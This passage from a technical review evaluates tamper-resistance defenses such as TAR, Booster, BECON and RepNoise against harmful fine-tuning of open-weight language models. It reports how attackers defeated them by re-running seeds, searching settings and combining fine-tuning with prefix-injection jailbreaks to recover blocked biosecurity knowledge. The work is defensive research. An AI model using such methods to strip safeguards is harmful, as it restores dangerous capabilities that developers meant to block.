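|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 64.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Accuracy on the film reviews was about the same with and without Booster, but the protection weakened as the dataset grew. On Llama-2-7B, the rate with Booster rose from 3.8% at 500 examples to 50.9% at 2,500, where ordinary safety training had a rate of 75.3%. The number of passes stayed the same, so the larger dataset also meant five times as many training steps. Booster helped only slightly when the benign part of the data consisted of general instructions instead of film reviews (36.7% versus 40.7%).

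The length of the simulated step, α, also mattered. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 gave rates of 4.7% and 8.3%, but with much larger steps the rate reached 78%, far worse than with no penalty. This may be partly because the approximation behind the penalty holds only for small steps.

Later tests were less favorable to Booster. *MetaDefense* (2025) compared defenses on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using attacks that combined fine-tuning with prefix injection, a jailbreak technique. Attack success against Booster was 59.4% after 20 passes and 71.2% after 100. Against ordinary safety training, it was 41.4% and 74.3%, so Booster did worse after 20 passes and only slightly better after 100. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested Booster against attacks that update every weight. Across three attack datasets and three sets of test requests, attack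 success averaged 57.0% against Booster and 54.7% against plain refusal training. Zloczower and colleagues also found that Booster models became more harmful under continued training.

One would expect these results from a penalty that examines only the first step. But the later tests also changed the models, the attack data and which weights the attacker could update, so these changes could also have contributed.

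### How long the simulated attack should be

Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR models trained with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They attacked each model for 1,000 steps on held-out biosecurity text. The loss plateaued for every model, and the plateau was higher and lasted longer as the inner loop grew. They conclude that a defender can increase resistance by using more compute, and they chose 64 steps to balance the two.

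The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of attack length from that of the scoring rule, because a longer inner loop also spreads the snapshots over more steps. The results for the longest attacks should also be treated with caution, because when Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack on a TAR model with the data in different orders, the outcomes agreed for the first 500 steps and then diverged.

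MLAC needed to simulate far fewer attack steps during training. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, 16 inner steps were enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps, a ratio of more than 60 to 1, compared with about 8 to 1 in TAR's standard tests. But a result from such a small classifier is weak evidence of how many inner steps a large language model needs.

PATCHER offered little protection with 50 simulated steps. Its resistance improved quickly as the number rose to 300, and further increases brought smaller gains. PATCHER attributes the diminishing returns to the simulated and real attacks using different data, which makes their paths diverge as they get longer. If so, a defender who can't guess the attacker's data gains less and less from simulating longer attacks.

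The simulated position doesn't have to be exact, though. A parallel version of PATCHER runs the attack and defense on separate processors, and the defender uses attacked weights that are a few rounds old. Its post-attack success was similar to the ordinary version's, and training took 1.55 hours instead of 2.25.

### Starting the inner loop further along the attack

A defender can train against the later part of an attack without scoring a long trajectory at every update. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) tested this idea on image protection in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*. Artists can add an almost invisible pattern to a picture before publishing it, to disrupt attempts to edit it with a generative model. Kang and colleagues trained the image model itself to produce a high-contrast design instead of a faithful copy when a picture contains this pattern. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune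 them to reconstruct protected pictures normally.

Their defense trains against that attack as follows.

1. Once per training epoch, the defender runs a simulated attack for a full pass through the training images and stores the total change in the attacked weights, Δ.
2. For each update, the defender adds Δ to the current weights and runs a short inner loop of three to five more attack steps, ending at weights ψ.
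3. The defender updates the original weights θ to minimize L_pres(θ) + λ · [ L_prot(ψ) + L_gap(ψ) + L_fid(ψ) ].

L_pres preserves both the protection and normal image quality before the attack. At the attacked weights, L_prot preserves the response to protected images, L_fid maintains the quality of unprotected ones, and L_gap adds a penalty only if the reconstruction of a protected image comes too close to the clean original. The defender treats Δ as a constant, much as PATCHER treats its stored displacement. Setting Δ to zero gives an ordinary short inner loop.

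The two versions differ only in Δ, so the experiment isolates the effect of a longer simulated attack better than most comparisons between defenses do. The table gives the perceptual distance between edits of protected and clean versions of the same picture, and a higher distance means stronger protection. A model with no special training scores 0.225. The last column measures how closely the model reproduces ordinary pictures compared with the original model, where higher is also better.

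| Training | Protection before attack | After 20 attack epochs | Fidelity on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only, no simulated attack | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Short inner loop | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| Short inner loop starting from Δ | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

With the short inner loop alone, a single attack epoch removed the protection. With Δ, protection was 0.714 after one attack epoch and 0.724 after ten. Kang and colleagues scored only the released weights and the end of the simulated attack, but the model also resisted in between. This is some evidence that scoring the endpoint can protect intermediate points, at least when the defender also scores the start.

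The measurements suggest that the short loop failed because it mostly trained the model to resist the start of an attack. After ten epochs, the real attack had moved the weights about 50 times as far as three simulated steps did, while Δ covered 59% of the real attack's distance. The short loop's direction also matched the real attack's less and less over time.

The longer simulation added 6.5 hours to a 36-hour training run. The larger drawback was image quality, which fell by about 4 dB compared with the short inner loop. The benefit also varied, and a second run with identical settings ended at 0.495 instead of 0.622. The attack updated only part of the model, and Kang and colleagues did not tune the attack to defeat this defense.

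The defender's choice of what to measure mattered as much as where along the attack trajectory to measure it. When Kang and colleagues removed L_gap and kept Δ, protection after 20 attack epochs fell to 0.161, and the attack succeeded within ten epochs.

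## Why some objectives produce a flat loss plateau

A defender can make harmful text hard for the attacked model to predict by maximizing either cross-entropy or entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues compared the two directly only once, when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer rounds to block hazardous knowledge. One run used clamped negative cross-entropy as the tamper-resistance loss, and the other used negative entropy. When they plotted each step of the simulated attacks, the two objectives produced very different trajectories.

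With cross-entropy as the outer-loop objective, the attacker's loss jumped at the start of the inner loop and then quickly fell. More outer-loop training made the jump larger, but the loss at later steps stayed low. With entropy as the objective, the defender made slower progress at first, but eventually the attacked model's entropy was high at every inner step and the attacker made little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value, rather than just raise its starting point.

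### How strong the evidence is

The plateau lasted well beyond the 64 steps that TAR simulates. In a 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's cross-entropy stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7 nats. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks, took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which the hazardous knowledge returned.

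Tamirisa and colleagues also tracked output entropy during this attack. It stayed close to its maximum of 11.76 nats for about the first 200 steps, which they take as a sign that the training worked as intended. But the loss was completely flat only in the remaining 800 steps, after the entropy had fallen, so a nearly uniform output can't have kept the loss flat for most of the attack. A loss of 7 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token, over 100 times better than a uniform guess. If the plateau was near that level, the attacker had learned something and then stopped improving.

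The comparison between the two objectives covers only one model and one type of safeguard, and the smoothed curves could hide short dips or spikes. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for this comparison or the benign capability of the two resulting models. They also don't say whether they tuned the weight on each loss separately, which matters because the same weight can affect two losses with different gradients very differently. Even repeated attacks on a single TAR model can give different results after 500 steps.

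Other experiments favor cross-entropy. Sondej and colleagues found that it did best in their loss-based tests once they controlled the size and direction of the defender's gradients. *DETER* (2026) compared several ways of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, and gradient ascent, which raises cross-entropy directly, gave the best trade-off between general loss and resistance to fine-tuning. The paper measured resistance by how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model match one trained on unfiltered data, relative to the amount needed for a model trained on filtered data. The results come from a single fine-tuning seed, and suppression during pretraining is a different setting from TAR's.

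*DETER* also reports a pattern similar to the early jump in TAR's cross-entropy run. The suppression updates could either share the optimizer's running statistics of past gradients with the rest of training or keep their own. Sharing them produced a higher medical loss at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps. Separate statistics gave equal or better resistance and did much less damage to performance on closely related benign text. The choice of loss may therefore not be the only reason an attacker's loss starts high and soon falls.

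### Where each objective pushes hardest

The gradients of the two objectives, given earlier, help to explain the difference. Both follow from the derivative of the softmax function:

∂p_j/∂z_i = p_j (1[i = j] − p_i)

For cross-entropy, setting j = y and dividing by −p_y gives p_i − 1[i = y], or p − e_y as a vector, where e_y is 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. For entropy, the calculation is

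∂H/∂z_i = −Σ_j p_j (1[i = j] − p_i)(log p_j + 1)
= −p_i (log p_i + 1) + p_i (1 − H)
= −p_i (log p_i + H)

which is zero at a uniform output.

One explanation for the plateau is saturation. Once the entropy at an early snapshot of the simulated attack nears its maximum, that snapshot adds almost nothing to TAR's summed gradient, so the update depends mainly on later snapshots where the attacker is still succeeding. Unclamped cross-entropy does not saturate this way.

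But Tamirisa and colleagues clamped the cross-entropy in this comparison, so its gradient also becomes zero once the loss reaches the limit (log|V| in their MLAC-AR baseline). Saturation alone therefore can't explain why the two runs differed.

The gradients also differ before they reach zero. Let q be the probability of the correct token, and suppose the remaining probability is spread evenly over all other tokens. The defender's push on the correct token's logit then has size 1 − q under cross-entropy and

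q(1 − q) · [ log( q/(1 − q) ) + log(|V| − 1) ]

under entropy. The table gives both for Llama 3's vocabulary.

| Probability of the correct token | Attacker's loss | Push from clamped cross-entropy | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
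| 1/128,256 (uniform) | 11.76 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients where the attacker is already doing badly, and the clamp has no effect until the loss reaches 11.76. Suppose the attacked model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 early in the attack and 0.9 near the end. The cross-entropy gradient is then ten times as large for the early snapshot as for the late one, while the entropy gradient is about 260 times as large for the late one. Changing the weight on the tamper-resistance loss doesn't alter these ratios.

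The first-order approximation may add to the imbalance because it is usually more accurate for early snapshots, which are closer to the starting weights. With cross-entropy, the largest gradients therefore also tend to be the most accurate, and both properties favor raising the loss at the start of the attack.

This account is an inference from the formulas, and real models rarely spread their remaining probability evenly. A defender could test it by keeping the clamped cross-entropy but giving later snapshots more weight. If that produced a plateau, the distribution of the gradient along the attack would explain much of the difference between the two objectives. If the loss still collapsed after the first few steps, something else about cross-entropy would have to be responsible.

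### Confident errors are easy to reverse

Another explanation is that maximizing cross-entropy allows confident errors, which fine-tuning may correct quickly, whereas maximizing entropy rules them out.

A model that predicts harmful text well might have a loss of 2 nats. The defender could raise the logit of one irrelevant token at every position until that token takes all but 0.006% of the probability. The correct token's probability would fall by a factor of about 17,000, which adds 9.76 nats and brings the loss to the clamp at 11.76, a perfect score under clamped cross-entropy. But the relative probabilities of all the other tokens would be unchanged, so the model's knowledge of harmful text would be intact.

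The model puts almost all its probability on one irrelevant token, so the attacker's gradient on that token's logit is close to +1 at every position. Every example in the attacker's data therefore pushes the same logit down, and a few updates may be enough to correct it. The entropy objective would give this model almost the worst possible score, because its output entropy is below 0.001 nats. Henderson and colleagues added calibration to MLAC to remove the same weakness in a two-class model.

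A trained model's errors would be less tidy than this. Confident errors can explain why a spike collapses, but not why 750 outer rounds failed to find a more durable solution. The defender also scores later snapshots, where an error the attacker has already reversed adds nothing to the score. The small gradients that cross-entropy produces at late snapshots could explain that failure.

Researchers could test this explanation by measuring output entropy during the spike. Low entropy would point to confident errors, and entropy near 11.76 nats would rule them out. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report this measurement for the cross-entropy run.

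### A uniform output does not stop the attacker

It is tempting to conclude that the attacker gets stuck because the model's output is uniform. But at a uniform output the attacker's gradient p − e_y has the component 1/|V| − 1 for the correct token and 1/|V| for each of the others. Its squared length is

(1 − 1/|V|)² + (|V| − 1)/|V|² = 1 − 1/|V|

When Llama 3 assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has a length of about 0.999996, compared with √2, or about 1.41, when the model is certain of a wrong token. An attacker who could adjust the logits directly, with a step size of 1, would raise the correct token's probability from 1 in 128,256 to one half in about a dozen steps. The loss is therefore not flat with respect to the logits, although the entropy that the defender maximizes is flat at the same point.

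The attacker, however, can only change the logits by changing the weights. With J_t as the matrix of derivatives of the logits at position t with respect to the weights, the attacker's gradient is

∇_θ CE = average over t of J_tᵀ (p_t − e_y(t))

where y(t) is the correct token at position t. Since p_t − e_y(t) has a length near 1, a flat loss must come from how the weights affect the logits. The entries of J_t could be small, so that changes in the weights barely affect the output. The terms for different positions could be large but cancel when averaged. Or the gradient could be large while the loss surface curves so sharply that each step overshoots. This conclusion is an inference from the formula, and none of the measurements by Tamirisa and colleagues test it directly.

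Cancellation would fit the shape of the 1,000-step curve. Suppose that the last hidden state is the same vector h at every position in hazardous text, so that it carries no information about the preceding words. The gradient for the output matrix is then

(p − f) hᵀ

where f gives the frequency of each token in the attacker's data. The attacker can still teach the model that "the" is more common than "ribosome", which lowers both the loss and the entropy. When p equals f, this gradient is zero, and the loss stops at the entropy of f, far above the loss of a model that uses context.

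If this idea is right, the attacker's loss and the model's output entropy should be about equal on the plateau, and both should be close to the entropy of the token frequencies. If the loss is much higher or lower than that, the model must be stuck in some other way.

To escape this state, the attacker has to train the earlier layers to carry context again. Random Mapping, TAR's initial safeguard, also tries to remove context from the hidden states, but by itself it failed against most fine-tuning attacks. Scrambling the hidden states is therefore not enough to resist these attacks. If this account is right, the two-loop training must also make the earlier layers slow to recover.

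A more general test would record the lengths of the weight and logit gradients at every step of an attack, for a TAR model and an undefended one. The explanation would gain support if the TAR model's logit gradients stayed near 1 in length while its weight gradients were much smaller than the undefended model's. Comparing the weight gradients from individual passages would then show whether each was small or whether they canceled when averaged. If the weight gradients were not small, measuring the curvature along the attacker's updates would show whether those updates were overshooting.

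### Making the harmful task ill-conditioned

Some researchers control the geometry of the harmful loss directly, under the name "model immunization". Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its condition number is

κ = σ_max / σ_min

the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A loss with a high condition number resembles a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force the attacker to take small steps, and small steps make slow progress along the gently sloping floor.

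For a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward at no less than some minimum rate in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖²

where w_t is the attacker's solution after t steps and w* is the best solution. With κ = 10, the right-hand side shrinks by a factor of almost 40,000 in 100 steps. With κ = 10,000, it shrinks by only 1%.

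Zheng and colleagues define an immunized model by three conditions. Compared with the raw inputs, the model's features must give the harmful task a much higher condition number, they must not raise the benign task's condition number, and performance on the benign task must stay about the same. Their theory covers a linear feature extractor θ and an attacker who trains only a linear layer on top of it. The Hessian is then θᵀKθ, where K is the covariance matrix of the attacker's data. If harmful and benign data vary most and least along the same directions, no θ can make one task ill-conditioned and the other well-conditioned. Immunization therefore requires the two datasets to differ in these directions, and such a difference may be hard to find between subjects as close as hazardous and ordinary biology.

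They compared their method with IMMA, an earlier defense for image generators that, much like MLAC, raises the harmful loss after simulated fine-tuning. The table shows the factor by which each method changed the condition number, relative to the raw input for the linear model and to the original features for the two image classifiers, ResNet18 and ViT. The harmful task for the classifiers was recognizing car models.

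| Model | Zheng and colleagues, harmful task | Benign task | IMMA, harmful task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| ResNet18 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| ViT | 7.9 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

IMMA either worsened the conditioning of both tasks or slightly improved both. Raising the loss after a simulated attack therefore doesn't necessarily make the harmful task harder to optimize than the benign one, which is consistent with TAR's cross-entropy run. The comparison favors Zheng and colleagues' method because it measures the quantity their method optimizes. It also includes no language models or entropy-based objectives.

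### Plateaus and small gradients

Training can be fast even when the condition number is high, because the formula above gives only an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the solution. For example, the loss ½(x² + 0.0001y²) has a condition number of 10,000. An attacker who starts at x = 1, y = 0 still reaches the minimum in one step of size 1, because all of the error is in the steep direction.

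Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make this criticism and add a second requirement. (The paper shares its first two authors with Antibody.) They derive lower limits on how much loss the attacker has left to remove. For a small learning rate η, the limit is

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{t+1} · [ L(θ_0) − L* ] − (η/2)(1 − σ_min η/2) · Σ_i (1 − 1/κ)^{t−i} ‖∇L(θ_i)‖²

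where L is the harmful loss, L* is its minimum and the sum runs over the attack steps. The first term shrinks slowly if the condition number is high. The second subtracts little if the gradients are small along the whole attack. A defender who wants this guarantee therefore needs both a high condition number and small gradients.

A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues answer this worry with the inequality

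L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² / (2σ_min)

which implies that a model with a small gradient is close to the minimum only if σ_min is not too small. For the loss to be 5 nats above its minimum with a gradient of length 0.1, σ_min can be at most 0.001. A high plateau therefore requires at least one direction with very little curvature, which also tends to make the condition number high. The two requirements are less separate than they first appear.

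Their method, BECON, defines a plateau as a small drop in harmful loss after one step of fixed length against the harmful gradient. This is nearly the same as Booster's penalty, except that BECON gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. To raise the condition number, it splits each harmful batch into smaller groups and computes the average gradient g_k of each group. The full objective is

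L_align + λ₁ L_plateau + λ₂ min_k ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max_k ‖g_k‖²

where L_align is the loss on safe answers. The last two terms stand in for the smallest and largest singular values, which are too expensive to compute for a large model. They also create some tension within the objective, because the last term rewards a large gradient in one group while the plateau term penalizes the gradient of the whole batch. Both can be satisfied if gradients from different groups partly cancel.

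Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from a benign task. For malicious prompts, the table gives the percentage of responses that an automated classifier flagged as harmful.

| Benign task in the data | Ordinary safety training | Condition number only | Plateau only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
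| Grade-school math | 23.9% | 20.1% | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Film reviews | 36.3% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| News articles | 34.6% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The math results support the argument that plateaus matter beyond condition numbers. The other two rows do not, because the condition-number terms alone did slightly better than the plateau term, and combining them added little or nothing. The plateau term's math result is uncertain, since another comparison in the paper gives 8.9% for what appears to be the same variant. On the newer Qwen3-4B, the condition-number terms alone did better on math than the full method (3.1% versus 4.8%).

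BECON also helped block hazardous knowledge, a task closer to TAR's. Nguyen and colleagues combined it with negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. After three passes of relearning, accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions rose from 26% to 51% with the unlearning method alone but was still 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy was 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

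The paper measures the geometry directly only once, in a single small module of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the smallest singular value fell and the largest rose during training, as intended. The theory assumes a strongly convex loss and an attacker who computes each gradient on the full dataset, and neither assumption holds when someone fine-tunes a language model with Adam. BECON's protection faded under longer attacks and higher learning rates, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

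TAR has no term for gradients or curvature, but scoring a whole trajectory can affect both. For K small steps of plain gradient descent,

L(θ_0) − L(θ_K) ≈ η · Σ_k ‖∇L(θ_k)‖²

so an attacker whose loss barely falls must have encountered small gradients along the way. A defender who keeps the loss close to 11.76 at every snapshot has therefore also found a flat region, at least on the simulated path. This would be true whether the defender used entropy or clamped cross-entropy. In that case, the main difference between the objectives may lie in how easily training finds such a region, rather than in what happens once it gets there.

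Research on ordinary training suggests that flat regions with high loss exist. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies methods that disturb a network's weights during training so that it reaches a flatter part of the loss surface, where gradients were also smaller. With very large disturbances, training entered a flat region early and stalled before reaching a low loss. The experiments show that gradient-based training can get stuck while the loss is still high, although they did not involve harmful fine-tuning.

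### The limits of slowing an attacker down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is more skeptical of flat regions. It considers several ways to slow fine-tuning. A defender could look for a high-loss minimum that the attacker can't escape, but theoretical work on deep networks suggests that these are rare, and finding one is computationally intractable. The defender could move the weights far from any good solution to the harmful task, but pretrained weights usually start close to one. Simply flattening the loss is also unlikely to work, because lower curvature lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. The paper leaves open whether reducing curvature more selectively could offer some resistance.

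The remaining option is to increase the curvature, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. Rosati and colleagues built a defense that does this and found that it stopped ordinary fine-tuning, but also blocked benign fine-tuning. They then proved that an attacker who understands this type of defense can make training fast again by increasing the model's size linearly. The theorem applies to a broad class of methods that slow convergence, including their own. They think such methods can still prevent the accidental loss of safeguards and deter attackers with few resources, but can't secure a model against a capable attacker.

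It is less clear how far this limit applies to TAR. The proof concerns defenses that raise curvature by changing the size of the weights, whereas a TAR plateau may come from small or canceling gradients. Rosati and colleagues argue that defenses based on flattening are even easier to undo, but a plateau could also persist because the model no longer has the knowledge the attacker wants. The attacker would then have to supply that knowledge through training data, however fast the optimization. TAR's failure against parameter-efficient fine-tuning suggests that much of the knowledge was still there, since 500 training steps are more likely to uncover existing knowledge than to teach a subject from scratch.

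## Whether the plateau survives longer and different attacks

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues repeated some of the attacks and recovered most of the blocked knowledge.

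### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues tested the biosecurity model that TAR's developers had retrained after cleaning their data. They ran three 1,000-step attacks from the original evaluation five times each, using the original code and settings but a different random seed for each run. The seed determines the order of the attacker's training examples.

| Model | Accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions |
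|---|---|
| TAR before attack | 28% |
| TAR after attack, original report | near chance in two attacks, about 45% in the third |
| TAR after attack, best of five runs | over 60% in all three attacks |
| No defense | about 71% |

An accuracy of 60% is 35 points above chance, compared with 46 points for the undefended model, so the best runs restored at least three-quarters of the accuracy that TAR had removed. The originally reported figures were accurate and all fell within the range of the new runs, but each was only one result, and results varied widely between runs.

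That spread favors the attacker, who can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the attacker needs 1/p runs on average. With p = 1/5, the chance is 67% after five runs and 89% after ten. Five runs of 1,000 steps are about a tenth of the 48,000 attack steps that the defender simulated to train the model.

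Averages hide this advantage. Three runs that end at 25%, 25% and 65% average 38%, which looks like partial protection, but the attacker has a model that scores 65%. Qi and colleagues make a related objection to TAR's headline result, which in the first version was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, so the average doesn't show how well the best attack works.

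The same thing happened with RepNoise, a 2024 defense that doesn't simulate an attack, so fragile results aren't limited to training against simulated attacks. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activations on harmful requests toward random noise. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code never shuffled the data, so every run was identical. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and did five runs at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defense.

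Qi and colleagues also varied the training software, the fine-tuning settings, the fine-tuning data and the format of the test questions. With a widely used training library, attacks on both defenses succeeded more often and more consistently. In every run, one new configuration largely recovered the knowledge TAR had blocked. It used about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the same number as the original attack it resembled.

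### A fault in the data order

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and found that their own tests had missed it because their data-shuffling software used a default seed instead of the ones they had set. Their test attacks therefore presented the harmful examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training.

After fixing the fault, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times, each with a different data order. The loss plateau was consistent for the first 500 steps and much more variable after that. They point out that 500 steps, the length of their standard attacks, is still far more than the 64 TAR simulates.

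This is a fair defense of the narrower claim. The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so recovery by the end is compatible with a plateau over the first 500. But the fault also casts doubt on whether TAR removed the hazardous knowledge, because if it had, the order of the attacker's examples should matter little. Training may have fitted the model's resistance partly to particular data orders, or the original order may have happened to favor the defense. Attacking one model with both familiar and unfamiliar orders, several times each, would show which explanation is right.

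The reply also covers only data order. It doesn't explain the configuration in which Qi and colleagues found no plateau at all.

### Unstable first steps

Qi and colleagues found that in two of the original attacks, the attacker's loss jumped within the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused oversized updates that damaged the model, which then performed badly for the rest of the attack. In the new configuration, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

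Very large gradients at the start are consistent with the plateau arising because the loss surface curves so sharply that the attacker overshoots. They are evidence against explaining the plateau by small or canceling gradients, at least near the released weights. Gradients could still be small later if the attack starts in a steep region and moves the model into a flat one.

If so, the plateau occurs in a model that the attack has already damaged. That would also explain why TAR models that resist an attack lose accuracy on unrelated subjects. The defense would still stop attackers whose training goes wrong in this way, but offer little protection against anyone whose training stays stable.

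Qi and colleagues also tested whether the blocked knowledge was gone. They argue that if a model has lost some knowledge, training on data without that knowledge can't bring it back. Yet TAR's accuracy on the blocked questions largely recovered after fine-tuning on the biology text that the defender had meant to preserve. A language model had sorted the text into material to preserve and material to block, so some relevant facts could have slipped through. RepNoise provides clearer evidence, because it lost most of its protection after fine-tuning on a small set of entirely harmless examples. In both cases, the defense had most likely hidden the blocked abilities rather than removed them.

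### Fifteen defenses and their assumptions about the attacker

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker changes only the length of training. They first surveyed fifteen defenses and sorted them by how each is meant to make an attack fail. Twelve, including MLAC, TAR, Booster and Antibody, use "anchoring", which aims to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three, including CTRAP, use "self-destruction", which lets the model learn harmful behavior but makes it lose general ability in the process.

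They also sorted the defenses by the form of the defender's loss. In the table, L_align is the ordinary training loss on safe and useful answers, L_h is the cross-entropy on the harmful task, δ is a small disturbance to the model's weights or activations, and α, β and λ are fixed coefficients.

| Template | Characteristic term in the defender's loss | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | max over small δ of L_align(θ + δ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
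| Information removal | −β L_h(θ) + α · (penalty on useful structure in harmful activations) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | λ L_TR(attack(θ)) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | a term that ties progress on harmful data to losses on benign data | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. LoX edits the weights directly instead of minimizing a loss, but it aims for the same kind of flat region as the other robust-basin methods.

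Only the look-ahead defenses have an inner loop, and they include both anchoring and self-destruction methods.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness. Each protects the model against a limited attacker, such as one who makes small changes or trains for a few steps, and nothing enforces the protection after release. With enough training, they argue, the model leaves the region that the defender prepared. Protection can still extend beyond the attacks the defender assumed. TAR's plateau, for example, lasted several times longer than its simulated attacks. How much further protection extends has to be tested by experiment.

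### Three passes through the same harmful data

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes (3,375 steps), once at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs, plus 12 runs on undefended models for comparison.

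Harmfulness and capability were measured at 21 points in each run. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, measured harmfulness by scoring answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how useful each answer would be to the person asking. The capability measure used 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended models, so there is little sign of a substantial delay in those runs.

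The clearest results were for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defenses made almost no difference after three passes. All six defended models, including those with Booster and CTRAP, ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528.

CTRAP did slightly better on Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but capability fell by about 13%, from 0.574 to 0.501. CTRAP is designed to make capability collapse under attack, and this drop is far smaller than that. It would still exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set for a successful attack, although they use a different capability test and an attacker could stop earlier.

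The exception was VAA (Vulnerability-Aware Alignment) on Zephyr, a defense that perturbs the weights during safety training and emphasizes the examples the model handles worst. Harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more useful harmful answers, a damaged model can get a low harmfulness score without being more likely to refuse. VAA on Qwen3 showed a similar pattern. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, close to random guessing on four-choice questions.

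Each run used a single seed, and the attacks all presented the data in the same order. After the experience with TAR, this matters more where the defense held than where it failed, because one successful attack shows that a particular defended model can be broken, but one failed attack doesn't show that the next will fail too. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

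The count of 72 out of 72 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rise of 0.022 counts as much as a rise of 0.520. The comparison with undefended models is more informative, and its results vary widely across defenses and models.

Neither MLAC nor TAR was among the six. Booster and CTRAP, the two look-ahead defenses in the experiment, each simulate only one attack step. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about plateaus produced by scoring a long simulated attack. It includes a schematic of one possible mechanism, in which the released model sits on a flat stretch of harmful loss and later slides down a slope, but the schematic doesn't plot measured losses. It also fits poorly with the TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested, where the gradients were largest at the start.

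### Searching for the attacker's best settings

For each combination of model and attack, TamperBench (Hossain and colleagues, February 2026) automatically tried 40 attack settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model within the 10% limit on lost capability. Hossain and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, but their results aren't directly comparable with those of Zloczower and colleagues because the attacks and test requests differ.

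They tested TAR in two forms. For the weights that TAR's developers released, the worst result over all attacks was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the TAR model was much less capable to begin with, and the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score. A successful attack on TAR could therefore leave the attacker with a far weaker model than one on the undefended model.

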